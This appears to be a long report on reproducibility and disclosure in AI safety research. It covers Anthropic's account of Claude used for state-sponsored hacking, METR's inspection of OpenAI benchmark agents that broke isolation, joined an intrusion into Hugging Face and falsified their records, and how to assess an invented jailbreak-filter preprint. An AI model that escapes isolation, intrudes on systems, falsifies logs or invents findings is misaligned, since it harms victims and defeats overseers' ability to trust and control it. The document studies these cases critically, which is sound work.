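| L3: delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for the delay now, and the material itself once the risk has fallen or defences exist | The wording appears after companies have blocked the attack |

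Authors can combine the three levels, so they don't really form a single scale. The role-play authors could publish a redacted paper today, give the wording to two laboratories and promise to make it public in a year. That would be much better than using any one level alone.

L2 does not oblige the vetted outsiders to run the attack or report what they find. If no vetted researcher has accepted a preprint's offer to share its prompts, the preprint is no better supported than one that simply redacts them.

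Navaie also proposes a procedure for deciding what to withhold, as part of a wider code of research practice. A committee of at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would write down who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or limited access could reduce it, which level applies, and when to reconsider. Its members would sign a public log entry that names the kind of material withheld but not its content. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, at least half of whose members would have to be new.

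The public log is the most useful part, because authors would need to write only a few lines and could no longer use "withheld for safety" as a catch-all. The committee seems too much to ask of two students with one dangerous prompt. It also includes the lead researcher, who has the most to gain if nobody can check the result. Navaie has not yet tested the procedure with a journal, funder or laboratory.

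### Anthropic's report on an espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's model Claude for hacking. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The report's best-known claim is that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical operations" independently.

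Anthropic says it based this figure on the pace of the activity, the volume of requests and the patterns in them, but it gives no counts and doesn't define an operation. Its examples make the figure harder to interpret. In one, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a human for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and a human for 5 to 20 minutes. If the shorter times in each example go together, and the longer ones do too, humans did about 3 to 5% of the work by time, whereas Anthropic puts their share of the total effort at 10 to 20%. Either Anthropic was not measuring time or these examples are not typical.

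The answer also depends on what counts as part of the attack. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, and that humans did it (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). Anthropic also says it can see only what happened in Claude. Any work the hackers did elsewhere would be missing from its records, making the AI's share look too large.

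Security researchers mostly complained about the report's lack of indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised the ransomware paper, said the report therefore contained nothing defenders could act on. The Stack quotes a security consultant with the same complaint. According to a news report stored in the AI Incident Database, Anthropic did not answer the news site BleepingComputer's requests for technical information.

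Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators with technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the general public. In Navaie's terms, this is controlled access. It may have helped the recipients, but Klein did not name them or include a statement from any of them. Under STREAM's rule for sensitive details, private sharing of this kind wouldn't count without such a statement.

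Publishing the indicators would have helped outsiders confirm that the intrusions took place, but to settle the 80 to 90% claim, someone independent would have to examine Anthropic's records of how the hackers used Claude. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, came closer to identifying the missing evidence. She gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still didn't know how often humans had to step in or where the model had made things up. Anthropic could have answered much of that by publishing a few counts, which would not have helped attackers. She also wanted prompts and code samples, but the case for keeping those secret is much stronger.

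Anthropic sells Claude to people who defend computer systems, and the report recommends AI for that purpose, so the company could gain from an impressive story. But Anthropic also admitted that hackers had got past its safeguards, and that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. Readers can reasonably believe that the campaign happened, and treat "80 to 90%" as the company's estimate of something it did not define.

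### METR's inspection of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

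The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They also talked at some length with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that used the board.

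They then tested how complete the new data was by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Even if all 100 messages had matched, up to about 3% of the board's messages could still lack a transcript. Some transcripts also had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity. This check is a good example of what inspectors can do when they can't collect the data themselves.

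OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's systems, and the company's plans for preventing another attack. The investigators did not check OpenAI's report on the incident. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted a model after the incident and barred its researchers from using it. This was apparently the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, so nobody could run them again.

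The records were not fully reliable. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. But the agents had tried to falsify their records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. All the false entries the investigators found were small and easy to spot, though they could not rule out better-hidden ones. They also thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy of the message board, but could not rule it out. When OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, agents had already gained administrator rights over the system that held it.

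The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents missed a large amount of data in an early figure and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could, but they expect errors remain and can't rule out that the model misled them deliberately.

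They were also not wholly independent of OpenAI. They took no payment from it but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed part of one agent's name to protect its intellectual property. The investigators say the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except in the places they mark. They also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting inspectors and that this affected some of their wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

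Few of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored disclosed nearly this much about access and payment. The disclosure helps readers see which findings they can trust more. The figures of 1,200 and 700 agents come from records that named outsiders searched and tested for gaps. The conclusion that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark scored them, not to steal its answers, is less certain because it depends more on the AI summaries. Anthropic's 80 to 90% figure has had no comparable public check, although a few outsiders with a week's access to the company's records could probably have said what it measured.

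According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to also establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The company would also have to give investigators access to its training records, which are among its most commercially sensitive information.

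## What reproducibility rules require, whether they work, and what they should require

Authors who leave out their code or prompts without giving a reason usually break no rule. arXiv posts papers without code, and most conferences request code but don't require it. There is fair evidence that stricter rules lead authors to release more material, but hardly any that they make published results more likely to be correct.

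### What NeurIPS asks of authors

Everyone who submits a paper to NeurIPS fills in a checklist about its methods, data and code. They answer each question yes, no or n/a, and can add a sentence or two of explanation. "No" is an acceptable answer to the question about sharing code.

The third answer, n/a, is ambiguous because it can mean either that a question does not apply or that the information is not available. A theorist with no experiments and an experimenter who has lost the settings can give the same answer, so the explanation is more useful to a reader than the answer.

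The 2026 NeurIPS template allows nine pages of content, not counting references, the checklist or technical appendices. The page limit is therefore no reason to post a NeurIPS paper without its appendix.

For new datasets, NeurIPS recommends a repository that will preserve the data long term and a persistent identifier, such as a DOI, which keeps pointing to the data even if its web address changes. Authors who can't follow this advice should explain why. The conference's evaluations and datasets track is stricter, and in 2026 it required authors to submit any datasets and code by the full-paper deadline so reviewers could open the files before deciding.

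NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2019, along with a policy that encouraged authors to submit code. Joelle Pineau and the other organisers later reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019. The programme probably caused some of this increase. Code sharing was becoming more common anyway, but at the four smaller security conferences in the 2025 audit the share rose by only about 5 percentage points a year.

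The share of papers with code may not have risen much since. In the RECLAIM study, a language model could fully verify the released material of 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers, and 77% of those came with code. If none of the other 313 papers in the sample had code, the overall share would be only 53%.

### Badges and open-science policies at security conferences

USENIX Security has offered artifact evaluation since 2020, and CCS and NDSS have since added their own. Since 2025, USENIX Security has also expected authors to share their artifacts by default and to explain in the paper anything they withhold. Readers should see more explanations as a result, because 243 of the 269 machine-learning security papers with unavailable data did not say why it was unavailable.

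Artifact evaluation comes after acceptance, so a committee that fails to reproduce a paper's reported results can withhold a badge but can't stop its publication. The audits found no clear rise in code release after USENIX Security began evaluating artifacts, though their test had little chance of detecting one. At ACSAC, where the committee helps authors fix their code, evaluated artifacts ran more often than unevaluated ones.

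Language models could do some of a committee's work. An agent's attempt to reproduce a paper cost about $12 in the RECLAIM study, so a conference could try 500 artifacts for about $6,000. But the agents in that study often reported successful reproductions that the grader rejected, so a committee shouldn't award a badge based only on an agent's report. Agents would be more useful before the deadline, for finding missing files and broken installations. An author can check a reported problem in a few minutes and fix it.

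### Why the effect on correctness is unknown

Suppose 10% of a conference's papers contain a serious error and a new rule halves that share. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance threshold, researchers would need to check about 430 papers from before the rule and 430 from after. At 25 hours a paper, the upper end of the forum researcher's estimate, that would take 21,500 hours, or about 14 people working for a year. To detect a rise in code sharing from 50% to 75%, they would need to check only about 55 papers from each period, at a few minutes per paper.

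This difference in effort largely explains why studies of these rules count links and badges. It also means that the rules may affect correctness even though evidence of an effect is lacking. For example, authors who have to prepare their code for strangers may well find mistakes in it.

Rerunning a paper's code does not catch every error. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a *Nature* paper and two NeurIPS papers in which researchers trained neural networks to track their position. The networks developed activity patterns like those in mammals' brains, and the researchers presented this as a natural result of the task. In earlier work, Schaeffer and others argued that the researchers had built the patterns in through subtle design choices. If that criticism is right, anyone who reran the code would have seen the same patterns and might have taken them as confirmation.

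Even public criticism can take years to arrive. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2021 re-examination of more than 16 prominent publications on deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error. The re-examination concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had claimed. Some of the publications were six years old by then.

### arXiv's one-year ban

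arXiv's main new rules in 2026 concern unchecked machine-written text and the number of submissions, not missing code. In May, Thomas Dietterich, who chaired its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who post a language model's output without checking it. According to ETV Bharat (2026), one offence is enough. A moderator has to flag the paper, a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and the authors can appeal. When the year is over, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept any further paper by those authors before they can post it on arXiv.

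The evidence has to be "incontrovertible", such as an invented reference or a leftover chatbot comment. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, used the same word when he explained the threshold to CERN Courier.

Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) quotes several objecting researchers mostly to mock them, but some of their points deserve an answer. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, asked what happens when one author can't verify a citation because it is in a foreign language or concerns technical material that only a co-author understands. arXiv says everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all of it. If that means judging every source, it is a lot to ask of everyone who signs a particle physics article with 99 authors. But any of them can look up a title to see whether the work exists, which is much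 easier and is enough to catch an invented reference.

Luca Ambrogioni, an AI researcher at the Donders Institute in the Netherlands, called the rule far too strict. He argued that leaving in a prompt by mistake is sloppy but fairly harmless, and that the penalty amounts to a lifetime ban. He has a point about the duration, since the requirement of prior peer review has no stated end. That requirement would be especially hard on safety researchers, because much of their work never goes to a journal. They might not be able to use the Alignment Journal either, because it requires nearly every submission to be on a preprint server already, though arXiv is not the only such server.

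Ambrogioni also noted that papers are long, and that a copying mistake can slip into the supplement even when the work is otherwise good. A team can therefore lower its risk of a ban by leaving out the appendix, even though readers need it. Papers about attacks on chatbots are especially at risk because their appendices legitimately contain prompts and chatbot replies, and a moderator has to tell a quoted reply from one that the authors forgot to delete. The second check by a section chair and the right of appeal should catch most moderators' mistakes, but authors can help by marking where each quoted output begins and ends.

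Neal Amin, a former neuroscientist who founded a biotech company, called the ban an overreaction and the start of gatekeeping. arXiv still lets authors use AI in their research, so the ban doesn't have to exclude anyone who checks the result.

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv might find it impossible to enforce at scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates that, before the ban, nearly four-fifths of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. Repeating that study on papers from after May 2026 would show whether authors have become more careful. Even if the ban eliminated invented references, it would not give readers better access to code or data.

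### arXiv's limit on submissions

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions per calendar month. Boboris explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that the limit is a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI tools. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latest month's papers had led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Submissions grew fastest in the artificial intelligence category, where the Russian news site The Insider (2026) reports that they rose more than sixfold over the same two years.

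arXiv had already tightened its entry rules in January. According to Gault (2026), new authors now need an endorsement from an established one, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. Moderators could also already limit prolific submitters at their own discretion. In a statement that Gault quotes, Dietterich said that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers, and that the extra work could delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

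The limit didn't reduce total submissions in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. Growth at the average rate of the previous two years would have produced about 41,500. One month is too short to judge the effect, because submissions vary with the season. arXiv mainly wanted to save its moderators' time, so the hours they spend on papers they reject would be a better measure.

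Teams can also get around the limit, because a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns uploading. Five co-authors could post ten papers a month between them. Rejected papers do count toward the limit, which gives people a reason not to submit weak ones.

The rule could indirectly improve papers if authors stop splitting one study into several thin articles. It could also do harm if it applies to corrections. Telescoper couldn't tell from arXiv's explanation whether replacing an existing paper counts toward the limit. If it does, an author who has posted two new papers in a month would have to wait until the next month to add a missing appendix to an old one. arXiv should exempt revised versions and say so.

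### Navaie's eight principles

Navaie proposes a much more demanding code for research on AI safety and alignment. A scorer gives each paper 0, 1 or 2 for each of eight principles.

| Principle | What earns full marks |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Enough code, data and evaluation software for real scrutiny, or a documented plan for what the authors withhold |
| Full reporting | Failures and null results, funding and conflicts of interest, and a public way to correct errors |
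| Claims in proportion to evidence | Clear measures and baselines, with at least one check of robustness |
| Independent verification | A replication by another team, structured attacks by outsiders, or a package for hostile testing that others have used |
| Care of artifacts | A versioned release with a lasting identifier, a licence and someone responsible for upkeep |
| Red-teaming | A stated threat, systematic attempts to make the system fail, and a report of every outcome |
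| Uncertainty | A list of assumptions and known gaps, the remaining risk, and what would prove the claim wrong |
| Decision relevance | What the claim does and does not imply, when to rely on it, and what should change that advice |

Two scorers tried the scheme on eight alignment papers and agreed fairly well (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), so people can apply it consistently. This does not show that high-scoring papers are more often right.

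The list of duties in Navaie's paper is inconsistent in places with its scoring scheme. The eighth principle in the list is "epistemic hygiene", which covers devil's advocates and the labelling of conjecture, but in the scoring scheme it is decision relevance. Under the list, researchers must also commission a hostile replication of any major safety claim, but a paper can earn full marks for verification without one. A conference that adopted the code would have to choose between these versions.

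The case for the code rests partly on Navaie's pilot study of ten papers, in which he looked for five practices.

| Practice | Papers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst cases or attacks | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Discloses materials adequately | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| Reports results completely | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |

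All four papers that reported worst cases were about red-teaming or robustness, where worst-case tests are the subject of the research. Nine papers discussed their limitations, but Navaie's criterion for that was easy to meet.

Navaie found no independent verification among the papers. He considers this his clearest finding and thinks the confidence interval is enough to show that the practice can't be common. But the interval allows only for chance in choosing the papers, not for mistakes by the one person who coded them. More importantly, a paper can cite a replication only if it was done before publication, and most replications come later. Someone would have to search the later literature for each alignment paper to find out how often other teams check them. Navaie plans a larger study of at least 30 papers with two coders. If it also finds no independent verification, the interval's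 upper limit will fall to about 11%, but the study will still miss replications done after publication.

How much of the code he applies depends on the kind of work. Exploratory work needs only labelled conjectures, a list of uncertainties and a disclosure of conflicts of interest. Empirical results that will steer further research should also come with an analysis plan, any null results and a replication package. Claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure need independent replication or hostile testing, and only claims that support a decision about deployment or governance need all eight principles. This seems right, because a wrong number in a notebook entry does much less harm than one in the case for releasing a model.

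Navaie also expects some people to follow the rules only superficially. His seven countermeasures include spot audits, a lottery that picks papers for independent verification, and a requirement to disclose any access to models or data that other researchers lack. The lottery is the most promising of these, since authors can't know in advance whose work it will pick.

### Refutations and reproductions at conferences

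Schaeffer and colleagues would leave peer review largely as it is and make it easier to correct papers afterwards. They doubt that conferences can screen out flawed papers, because volunteer reviewers have only a few weeks and NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. The big conferences also lack editorial boards that could remove a bad paper, and they can't force its authors to withdraw it.

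The proposed track for refutations and critiques would start as a pilot. Its name omits "reproducibility" because some papers have correct, repeatable results but a misleading conclusion. Researchers whose paper is criticised could take part in the review, which should catch critics who have misunderstood the method.

ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, already lets anyone comment on submissions. Schaeffer argued in a 2024 comment that evidence against one submission's claim had been suppressed. According to *Position*, the area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, then rejected the submission, but the conference overruled that decision and gave the paper a prominent place in the programme. The critics admit that such stories probably have two sides. A reviewed critique would at least have required somebody independent to examine both sides.

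A track that published only refutations would mislead readers, though. Suppose ten teams independently check a sound paper and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it fails. There is a 65% chance that at least one team would report a failure, and the track would not publish the successful checks.

The reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026 avoids this problem. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites confirmations, partial replications and failures. The organisers are running the track as an experiment with the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which has published such studies for years. A study must first pass review at the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR). The organisers then check mainly that it fits the track, and authors present the accepted studies at the conference in Sydney in December. These studies will not appear in the NeurIPS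 proceedings, so they may still carry less prestige than the papers they examine.

The track also seems to exclude studies of unpublished preprints and company model reports, because it covers claims from papers published in leading machine-learning conferences and journals since 2025. This gap matters for AI safety because nobody has refereed those documents. NeurIPS could close it by admitting studies of any preprint that other researchers have built on.

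Even in this track, sharing code is only "strongly recommended". The organisers tell authors to deposit it in the Software Heritage archive, which gives source code a permanent, citable identifier. They should make this compulsory. If a team reports that it couldn't reproduce a result but doesn't share its code, readers can't tell whether that team or the original one made the mistake.

### A minimum for machine-learning security papers

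No existing rule requires everything a reader of the role-play preprint would need. A reasonable minimum for empirical papers in this field has six parts.

| Requirement | What the role-play authors would supply | How someone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A complete file | Every appendix and table that the text mentions | Search the PDF for each one |
| An archived, versioned repository | The exact code behind the published numbers, under a permanent identifier | Open the link and compare the version with the one in the paper |
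| Raw outputs and scoring code | All the chatbot's answers, including refusals, with the judge's prompt and verdicts | Run the scoring code and see whether it gives 62 |
| Exact model versions | Identifiers for the chatbot and the judge, settings and test dates | Compare them with the provider's list of models |
| Counts beside percentages | "62 of 100", the number of runs and the number of wordings tried | Divide |
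| A reason for each omission | One line for every missing item, with a date for release or review | Compare the reasons with the rest of this table |

Raw outputs and scoring code add the most, because they let an outsider recount the result in minutes without access to the chatbot.

The main reason to use an archive rather than GitHub is that an archive keeps the version of the code that produced the published numbers. Avoiding dead links is a weaker reason, because links to archives break about as often as links to GitHub.

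This minimum excludes preregistration, outside replication and a list of uncertainties because requiring them would delay a student's first report of an attack by months. They are worth demanding when a company or government will rely on a claim, as Navaie proposes.

arXiv and the conferences would have to divide the work. If arXiv's moderators spent one more minute on each paper, October's submissions would have taken them another 700 hours. Software could do the simplest checks when an author uploads a file. It could look for a mention of Appendix C in a paper that has no Appendix C, a link that doesn't open or a repository with no files in it. Authors would get a warning and could still post the paper, because software makes mistakes and some repositories go public a day later.

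Conferences could refuse to review papers that neither include their outputs nor give a reason for leaving them out. NeurIPS already enforces its page limit this way. The files should be due with the submission, as in the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, so that reviewers can use them.

### Cost, danger, small teams and empty compliance

Chatbot experiments produce small files. If the role-play study tried 20 wordings on 100 requests, five times each, it would have produced 10,000 answers. At about 500 words an answer, they would take up around 30 megabytes, less than many slide presentations. Most of the burden is labour, and how much is needed depends on when the work begins. A team that saves every answer and verdict from the start might need an afternoon to tidy the files, but a team that kept only the totals would have to run the experiment again.

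Some papers' materials will be much harder to release. Trained models can be very large, and authors who collected data from people need time to remove names. Authors can meet the minimum without releasing such materials, as long as they give the reason.

Publishing harmful answers in full would sometimes be dangerous. The role-play paper could instead include a table with 100 rows, giving each request's number and broad category, whether the chatbot refused, and the judge's verdict. Readers could then recount the 62 successes but not check whether the verdicts were right, so vetted outsiders should also be offered the answers, as on Navaie's disclosure ladder.

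Two students with no funding can meet all six requirements if they plan for them. They would find it much harder to commission a hostile replication, so requiring one would favour large laboratories with contacts at other large laboratories. Students may also have more trouble with arXiv's endorsement rule, since they are less likely to know an established author. Conferences could help by offering free storage and a template that saves outputs in a standard form.

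Researchers can comply with any of these rules in form without making their work checkable. One audited paper had a badge for an available artifact but linked to an empty repository. A recount is harder to fake, because the released outputs have to add up to the number in the abstract. But a dishonest author could still have a language model write 62 convincing answers that the tested chatbot never gave.

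A small rerun would catch many such cases. Suppose the attack really works 40% of the time and a checker tries it on 30 of the requests, chosen at random. The most likely result is 12 successes, and an attack with a true rate of 62% would succeed 12 times or fewer only about 1% of the time. If a conference picked one paper in twenty for this treatment, a researcher with five papers a year would have a 23% chance of at least one check. A conference with 400 papers would need 20 reruns, most of them taking a few hours and costing a few dollars each. The organisers would have to do them soon after submission, before the provider changes or retires the chatbot.

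## Assessing one faulty preprint step by step

The preprint in this section is invented, and so are its authors, Arden and Voss, and the company that wants to use it. Arden and Voss describe a chatbot filter, a second language model that reads each reply before the user sees it and blocks harmful ones. According to their abstract, the filter cut the success rate of role-play attacks from 48% to 3% on 200 prompts. Their table shows 9 successes in 200, which is 4.5%. They print the filter's instructions in the main text but refer readers to Appendix C, which is missing from the file, for the attack prompts and the judge's scoring rule. The link to their code opens an error page on GitHub.

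An engineer at a company with a customer-service chatbot has to decide what to do with this paper.

### The claim and the decision

"The filter works" is too vague to check, so she writes down the authors' specific claim. On one named chatbot, role-play attacks succeeded on 48% of 200 prompts without the filter and 3% with it, as scored by the authors' judge model. The claim does not cover other kinds of attack, attackers who know about the filter, or how many harmless replies the filter blocks.

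Then she writes down the decision. The company will pay for the filter and accept slower replies if the filter keeps the success rate of role-play attacks below 20%. The company therefore needs only a much weaker claim than the one in the abstract to be true. Setting the threshold now also stops her from changing it later to suit her findings.

### Looking for the missing parts

The quickest check is the preprint's version history. arXiv shows the newest version by default, but according to its page *Submission Version Availability*, every public version stays available, even after the authors withdraw the paper, and one version may include an appendix, data or code that another lacks. arXiv also asks authors to give the reason for each new version in the comments field, according to *To replace an article*. This preprint has two versions. The comment on the second is "added references",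 and neither version has the appendix.

Readers can also download the source files for papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting system common in computer science, as *Viewing an article* describes. These files sometimes contain material that isn't in the PDF. The engineer finds a disabled line that would have inserted a file called "appendix_c", but the file is missing. It looks as if the authors planned an appendix and removed it before uploading. If she had found an old results table in the source, she could have used it as a clue, but she couldn't have treated it as one of the paper's claims, because it would have been a draft.

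Some authors put their code only in the supplement on a conference's review site. So when Salunkhe and colleagues looked for released code, they checked the LaTeX source and also OpenReview, the review site that several machine-learning conferences use. The engineer searches OpenReview and finds nothing.

Next she tries the archives. The Wayback Machine has one snapshot of the repository's front page, which gives the exact versions of the chatbot and the filter model. She also searches Software Heritage, which copies public code and its development history. *Archiving and referencing source code with Software Heritage* (2020) notes that it may already hold a project from a popular site without anyone having requested a copy. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) cites a study by Escamilla and colleagues of the repository links in 2.6 million articles. About 94% of the links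 still worked, and Software Heritage had copies of about 68% of the repositories. The share with copies may be lower for dead links, because the archive has less time to copy a repository that disappears quickly.

This kind of search can succeed long after the original site has gone. *Referencing Source Code Artifacts* (2020) describes a paper whose code was on Gitorious, a hosting site that closed. Software Heritage had saved the whole repository, and comparing it with the article showed that the authors had slightly simplified the code they printed. In the engineer's case, the code isn't in the archive, on the preprint authors' homepages or in their other repositories.

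### An email with a deadline

She writes to both authors to ask whether 6 or 9 of the 200 attacks succeeded, and whether they could send Appendix C and the chatbot's replies with the judge's verdicts. The first question takes a minute to answer, so she may learn something even if they have no time to prepare their files.

*Requirements Quality Research Artifacts* (Frattini, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of what to expect when writing to authors. The team contacted 35 authors about data and programs from software engineering papers. Most of this material had become unavailable or had never been public. They sent reminders after two and six weeks, then tried co-authors. After ten weeks, 19 authors had answered and 13 had dealt with the whole request. The team then asked established researchers in the field for help with contacts, after which 30 of 40 authors had replied.

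Authors often replied with an explanation instead of the files. The team recovered 13 of the 79 datasets and programs that had been unavailable. Authors had lost 19 of the datasets they could not supply and were unable to share another 11 because the contents were sensitive. Some of the papers were more than 20 years old, so a recent preprint's authors should be more likely to still have their files.

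The first reply took 23.8 days on average, so a one-week deadline would probably be too short. The engineer sends a reminder after two weeks and sets her deadline at six weeks. If the repository had still existed, she could have asked there in public, but that might not have been faster. Alrashedy and Binjahlan (2023) found in *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* that owners answered 41% of the questions and complaints posted on their research repositories, after about 23 days on average. That rate covers only the 47 repositories whose owners had answered at least once.

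Nobody replies to her by the deadline.

### If the dead link starts working again

If the link opens a repository with the right name a few months later, the authors may have restored it, or somebody else may have taken over the address. According to GitHub's *Personal account reference*, anyone can claim a username 90 days after its owner deletes the account. GitHub permanently blocks reuse of a repository's full name only in certain cases, such as when people copied the repository more than 100 times in the week before the deletion, which is rare for research repositories.

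An attacker could therefore register the old name, create a repository at the address printed in the preprint and wait for readers to run the code. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) measured this risk for tools that connect language models to other software. Of 1,379 dead links to such tools, 212 (15%) pointed to GitHub accounts that anyone could have registered. The study also found 304 renamed accounts whose old links still worked only because GitHub redirected visitors to the new name. Attackers could have claimed those old names too. Nobody seems to have counted such links in research papers.

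The engineer should also be careful with copies of the code on other people's accounts. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) explains that an attacker can make GitHub show another person's profile beside the attacker's code, so the author's name and picture prove little. It also cites a tool that found 26 malicious copies in a study of 35 cryptocurrency projects. A large number of stars, GitHub's version of likes, isn't reassuring either, because *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) describes how people can buy them. The engineer should check when the account was created, compare the files with any archived copy, and ask the authors about it, using an address she finds elsewhere.

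Code from honest authors can also be dangerous to run. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani and Rossow (2026) scanned 1,388 artifacts from papers at the four leading security conferences between 2023 and 2025 and got 132,431 warnings. They examined 250 of these in detail, five from each of the 50 most widespread types. More than half were false alarms. The other 112 pointed to real weaknesses, but an outsider could plausibly exploit only 10 of them. The 250 warnings were not a random sample, so these shares can't be applied to the full 132,431.

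One of the clearest cases involved pickle, a format in which Python programs save data. Loading a pickle file can run any code its creator put inside. The program in one artifact saved its results in a pickle file and later loaded that file before checking that it was still valid. Anyone who shared a test file with a specially made pickle file beside it could have run code on another researcher's computer. Machine-learning researchers often share models and saved results in this format, and the scanners produced warnings about unsafe loading in 611 of the artifacts. A conference badge doesn't show that an artifact is safe, because artifact evaluation committees only check whether the code works.

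The engineer should therefore run any recovered code on an isolated machine, such as a virtual or rented one that holds no passwords or private files. After installing the software, she should disconnect the machine from the internet. If the code must call a commercial chatbot, she can allow that one connection and give the code a new access key with a spending limit of a few dollars. An AI agent that runs the code for her needs the same restrictions.

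### Six successes or nine

The engineer still has the table. At least four explanations would fit the mismatch between 3% and 9 out of 200. The intervals below assume that the prompts are independent.

| Explanation | Success rate with the filter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The table is right and the abstract is out of date | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | 2.4–8.3% |
| The abstract is right and the table is out of date | 6 of 200 (3%) | 1.4–6.4% |
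| Both percentages come from a larger test set | 9 of 300 (3%) | 1.6–5.6% |
| The authors ran each prompt five times, and nine prompts produced all 30 successes | 9 of 200 prompts (4.5%), 30 of 1,000 attempts (3%) | 2.4–8.3% for prompts |

Under all four, the success rate is far below the company's limit of 20%, and the filter stops more than 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The mismatch therefore does not directly affect her decision. It would matter only for a narrower claim, such as that the filter beats an older one that let through 8 attacks in 200.

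The intervals would need to be wider if the 200 prompts were 20 requests, each in ten slightly different wordings. Appendix C would have shown whether they were.

### Other people's tests

To find out whether anyone else has tested the filter, the engineer looks through the papers that cite the preprint and searches for its title on forums, blogs and GitHub. She finds a survey article that repeats the 3% figure and two posts that recommend the filter. None of the writers tried it, so the article and posts add no evidence beyond the preprint itself.

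She would count a test as independent if people outside the team had run the filter themselves and published their numbers. A test on another chatbot would support the general idea more than the exact figures. She also looks for tests of similar filters, because this one is more likely to work if several teams have found that such filters stop most role-play attacks.

### A test that takes one day

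The engineer can rebuild the filter from the instructions in the main text and the model versions in the archived snapshot. She has no attack prompts, so she has to write her own. Like the RECLAIM team, she looks for the smallest experiment that could settle the claim and decides in advance what would count as failure.

She plans to write 50 role-play attacks and run them on the chatbot without the filter. If the reported 48% is about right, roughly 24 should succeed, and anything from 17 to 31 would be unsurprising. If only five succeed, her attacks are too weak to test the filter and she has to improve them first. Salunkhe and colleagues found that agents that successfully rebuilt a method made a similar check, comparing the rebuilt part with a number in the paper before using much computing time on it.

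She then runs the same 50 replies through the filter and counts the harmful ones that get past it. Six or more will count against the claim. If the true success rate is 4.5%, she will see six or more only 2.4% of the time. If it is 20%, she will see five or fewer only 4.8% of the time. The test is much worse at detecting smaller problems. A filter with a true rate of 10% would pass the test about 62% of the time.

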